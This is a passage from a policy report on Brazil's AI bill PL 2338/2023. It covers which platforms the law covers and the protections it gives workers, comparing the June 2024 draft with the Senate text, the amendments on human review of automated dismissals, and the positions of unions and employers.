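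ECA Digital covers services that minors are likely to use, even if the company did not design them for children. In *Comentários ao Substitutivo do PL 2628/22* (2025), the platform association Conselho Digital wanted to limit the law to services that clearly target minors or admit them under their terms of use. The broader test matters because teenagers use many of the same feeds as adults. An adult with the same problem as the girl cannot rely on this law.

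The digital-markets bill, PL 4675/2025, adds little on this point. The government's original version would let the competition authority, Cade, impose special obligations on the largest platforms, for example to stop them from favouring their own products in rankings. That could change the order of search results or shopping offers, but the aim would be to protect competition. The Chamber has passed the bill, but it still needs the Senate's approval.

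### Could the Chamber restore the item?

In August 2025 the Coalizão asked for social-media algorithms to be put back on the high-risk list. It sent its proposals to the Chamber's special committee and requested a meeting, according to *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA, contribuições sobre o rol de direitos*. It also wants credit scoring put back on the list and the preliminary risk assessment made compulsory again. In September Data Privacy Brasil proposed related measures against disinformation, including labels on AI-altered content, audits and digital-literacy programmes.

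These requests come from outside Congress, and the committee has not voted on them. Opponents of platform regulation also have proposals. In October 2025 Congress was debating rules against "digital censorship", according to Covington's *Brazil's Digital Policy Update* (2025), so a separate law might protect recommendation systems from regulation instead of imposing new duties on them.

If the deputies restore the item, they will also need to change Article 77. Otherwise the law would classify feeds as high-risk while Article 77 reserved their regulation for separate legislation.

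## What protection would workers get, and what was cut?

Workers would get most of their enforceable protection from the high-risk list. It includes software that screens job applicants, evaluates employees or helps decide whom to dismiss, so the people affected could demand an explanation and a human review. Article 58, written specifically for workers, only directs regulators to draw up guidelines with the Labour Ministry. It places no duty on employers, and nothing in the Senate text limits mass layoffs.

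### What changed between the drafts

The committee text of 5 December and the Senate text of 10 December have the same labour clauses, because senators changed only Article 44 on the floor. Those clauses differ from the draft that Gomes presented in June 2024.

| Subject | June 2024 draft | Senate text | Duty on employers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, promotion, evaluation, dismissal | High-risk (Art. 14, III) | High-risk (Art. 14, III) | Yes |
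| Allocating tasks and monitoring workers | High-risk (Art. 14, III) | No longer named | Only if another item covers it |
| Assessing a system's risk before use | Compulsory | Good practice | No longer |
| Explanation, challenge, human review | High-risk systems and others with significant legal effects (Art. 6) | High-risk systems (Art. 6) | Yes |
| Job losses, workplace safety, collective bargaining | Guidelines (Art. 55) | Guidelines (Art. 58) | No |
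| Continuous training | Public programmes (Art. 68) | Added to the guidelines (Art. 58) | No |
| Mass layoffs | No limit | No limit | No |

The June draft had no special rule on automated dismissal either. If the Senate cut such a rule, or a limit on layoffs, Gomes must have added it in his July revision and dropped it by November. That would fit Data Privacy Brasil's complaint that the November version set back workers' fundamental rights. The group also said the text fell short on the "protection from automation" that Article 7 of the Constitution promises workers. The Constitution leaves the content of that protection to ordinary legislation, so a weak AI law would leave workers with little of what Article 7 promises.

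### Which uses at work are high-risk?

Article 14, III covers AI used in recruitment, in screening and evaluating candidates, in decisions on promotion or ending a working relationship, and in evaluating people's performance and behaviour. An employer using such software would count as an AI operator and have to carry out an impact assessment.

The June version also listed assigning tasks and monitoring workers as high-risk uses. Gomes did not mention their deletion when he read out his changes on 28 November and 5 December. The deletion matters in a warehouse, where software may set the pace of work long before anyone is dismissed for failing to keep up. The list is open, so a regulator could restore these uses, but until then an employer could argue that a program that only assigns tasks is not high-risk.

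Couriers and drivers who work through apps are partly covered. The item extends to "access to self-employment", and Article 6 protects anyone a high-risk system affects, with or without an employment contract. If an app automatically closes a courier's account, she could therefore argue that the software ended a working relationship. She would find it harder to challenge how the app distributes deliveries, because that is task allocation. The item still mentions "management of workers", but as a field in which evaluation takes place, not as a separate use. Her best argument would be that the distribution depends on an evaluation, because the app gives fewer deliveries to people with low ratings.

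*Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023*, from SEESP, the engineers' union of São Paulo state, criticises the bill for having no specific rules on digital platforms. The union wants rules that guarantee decent working conditions and stop unqualified people from practising regulated professions such as engineering. It credits the bill with strengthening human review of automated decisions on pay, hours and safety, but finds the provisions short of detail. This praise overstates the protection on hours, because the list no longer names task allocation.

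### Human review of dismissals

Two proposals would have gone further than Article 6. Senator Styvenson Valentim wanted AI systems always to assist human decision-makers and never to replace them. Gomes rejected this in June, arguing that many systems, such as those that control camera settings or protect electrical networks, have to act without supervision. Those are good reasons not to apply the rule to every AI system, but they don't explain why a company would need to dismiss people too quickly for a human to make the decision.

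Humberto Costa made a narrower proposal for human review of automated decisions, which he called an elementary right. According to the Senado Federal minutes, he told the committee on 5 December that app workers already complain of losing their accounts without knowing why, or because a customer gave wrong information. He expected human-resources departments to leave more such decisions to machines, and warned that a company could set an algorithm to hire only white people or to dismiss someone for the smallest mistake.

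The same day he filed Amendment 216, which would have added a fifth aim to Article 58: guaranteeing human review of automated decisions that discipline or dismiss workers. It fell with the other floor amendments. Article 58 only lists aims for guidelines, so even with the amendment, a dismissed worker would have had to rely on Article 6 or wait for regulators to turn the aim into a rule. In his written justification, he also discussed hiring at length, using Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool as his main example. That system had learned from the company's past applications to prefer men. The example supports checking automated decisions, but recruitment was already on the high-risk list.

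### The guidelines, layoffs and retraining

Under the June draft, a council of regulators would write the guidelines with the Labour Ministry. The guidelines were meant to reduce harm to workers, especially the risk of losing jobs and career opportunities, increase benefits such as safer workplaces, and give weight to collective bargaining. Although public bodies must write the guidelines, the bill does not require a company to negotiate with a union before it installs an AI system.

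Gomes openly acknowledged that the article does little. On 5 December he rejected three amendments to it (152, 180 and 188), saying that it offered minimum guarantees and was "only guiding public policies", so that the executive could let the debate mature. That reasoning would apply equally to proposals to delete the article or strengthen it.

Senator Paulo Paim of the Workers' Party proposed a binding rule in an amendment to an earlier AI bill, PL 872/2021. It would have required a study of the effect on jobs and proof of a benefit to society before anyone used AI in public or consumer services. Gomes said his labour section took up the "logic" of that amendment, but the section kept the concern about jobs and dropped both requirements. Paim's test was probably too broad, since a small shop would have needed to prove a benefit to society before putting a chatbot on its website. Requiring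 only a study, and only from large employers planning large job cuts, would have avoided that problem.

Training is the only subject on which the guidelines were expanded. In November, Gomes added the aim of promoting continuous training programmes, following an amendment by Fabiano Contarato. He also credited Rogério Carvalho, who had asked that week for training and some protection for new forms of work, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Five other amendments on the subject, from Izalci Lucas and Mecias de Jesus, counted as partly accepted in November and as rejected a week later, but the training aim stayed in the guidelines.

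The June draft separately required federal, state and municipal governments to run programmes for workers affected by AI, including retraining and help in finding new jobs. It did not set a budget, entitle individual workers to a place, or require companies that replaced workers to pay. Deputies who want something firmer can draw on a study by the Chamber's legislative consultants, Câmara dos Deputados (2026), which covers other countries' training programmes for AI and has a chapter on the bill and employment.

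### One dismissal under three sets of rules

Suppose a warehouse in Cajamar, outside São Paulo, scores its workers on speed and errors. One woman's scanner keeps failing, so her score drops and the company dismisses her.

Under Article 20 of Brazil's data-protection law, Law 13.709/2018, a worker can already ask for a review of a decision based solely on automated processing, and for clear information about the criteria, subject to trade secrets. If the company withholds the information as secret, the data-protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. But a person doesn't have to carry out the review, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. The word "solely" is a bigger obstacle, because if a manager looked at an automated score and signed the dismissal, the company can say that a human made the decision.

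Under the Senate text she would be better off. Her score comes from a system that evaluates performance, which is high-risk, and Article 6 covers a system's recommendations and predictions as well as its decisions. She could ask why she scored badly, challenge the result and request a human review, in which she could point to the faulty scanner. Skipping the voluntary risk assessment would not exempt the company, because Article 14 itself lists this use as high-risk. If the company refused her requests, she might still have to persuade a regulator or a judge that Article 14 covers her case.

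The June draft would have given her a little more protection. The software that set her pace and monitored her would also have counted as high-risk. The company would have had to assess the system before using it and keep the record for five years, which could have helped her in court. The draft also required an explanation to include the data used, their source, the criteria applied to her and, where appropriate, their weight. But Article 8 excused operators from human review if it was impossible or took disproportionate effort, as long as they found another effective way to reconsider the decision. A company with thousands of warehouse workers might have claimed that exemption.

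None of these rules guarantees that she gets her job back. Brazilian employers can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason if they pay the compensation the law requires, so the company could admit that the score was wrong and dismiss her anyway. A review would help her more if the company alleges misconduct or negligence, since she would then lose much of the compensation, or if the score is discriminatory. For discriminatory dismissals, Law 9.029/1995 lets a worker choose between reinstatement and double pay for the period she was out of work.

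### What unions and employers wanted

Brazil's union federations, the Centrais Sindicais, issued a joint note supporting the bill while it was in the Senate. They called the regulation "fundamental" and argued that AI was spreading through every kind of professional activity. Their support makes sense even though the labour article, Article 58, is weak, because workers would gain more from the high-risk rules.

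SEESP wants workers' federations to have seats in the SIA, the bill's system of regulators. Gomes had already rejected Amendment 150, which would have given seats to employers' confederations, on the grounds that the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent interest groups. That reason applies equally to workers' federations. But Brasil de Fato reports that the SIA would also include self-regulation bodies, which companies can form among themselves. Employers could therefore gain a voice through those bodies that unions would not have.

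The industry confederation CNI, which had opposed the bill, seems to have found the December text acceptable. Gomes, the rapporteur, thanked it before the committee vote and said it had indicated "convergence" with the text. He also thanked the São Paulo industry federation, Fiesp, and the banks' federation, Febraban, for their support. Such thanks are weak evidence of CNI's view of the labour clauses in particular, though employers had little to fear from these.

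The employers' general objection is that labour law already deals with unfair treatment and that further duties would discourage companies from adopting AI. IAB's *Parecer*, an opinion by the lawyers' institute on the July draft, accepts the need for a law but similarly warns that too much regulation, or rules on matters legislators don't yet understand, could block innovation.

The objection is somewhat convincing on layoffs, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that an employer must involve the union before a mass dismissal, whether or not software is the cause, although the union does not have to agree. The objection is less convincing on automated scores. Labour courts can hear the warehouse worker's case, but she first needs to know that a score led to her dismissal and how the company calculated it. Costa made this point about app workers, and existing law only partly addresses it.

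Article 58 is unlikely to deter companies from adopting AI, because it imposes no obligations on them. An impact assessment costs money, and a small firm may decide that a hiring tool isn't worth the expense. That is a reason to simplify the assessment for small employers, but a human review of a dismissal should cost little by comparison, unless the company dismisses very large numbers of people.

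### Performers, journalists and the evidence on jobs

Creative workers, including the journalists' federation Fenaj, have put more effort into copyright than into Article 58. Gomes listed voice actors among the groups he had heard from, but the text protects them mainly through the rules on voice and image. Those rules help an actor whose voice a company clones, but one who loses work to a synthetic voice that resembles nobody would have only the guidelines on job losses.

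Paula Guedes of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede told Brasil de Fato that many digital artists were already losing their jobs to AI, though she gave no figure. She cited these losses as a reason to protect copyright.

Broader predictions about employment have also used little Brazilian data. At a Senado Federal hearing on 13 October 2025, a speaker used a worldwide estimate to argue that millions of workers would need retraining. The speaker also quoted Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan's *2041*, a book that combines short stories with forecasts, to warn that mass unemployment could bring depression, suicide and social unrest. Such predictions may justify preparing for large job losses, but deputies can't learn from them which Brazilian workers need help first. The study of effects on jobs that Paim wanted would have provided some of that information, service by service.
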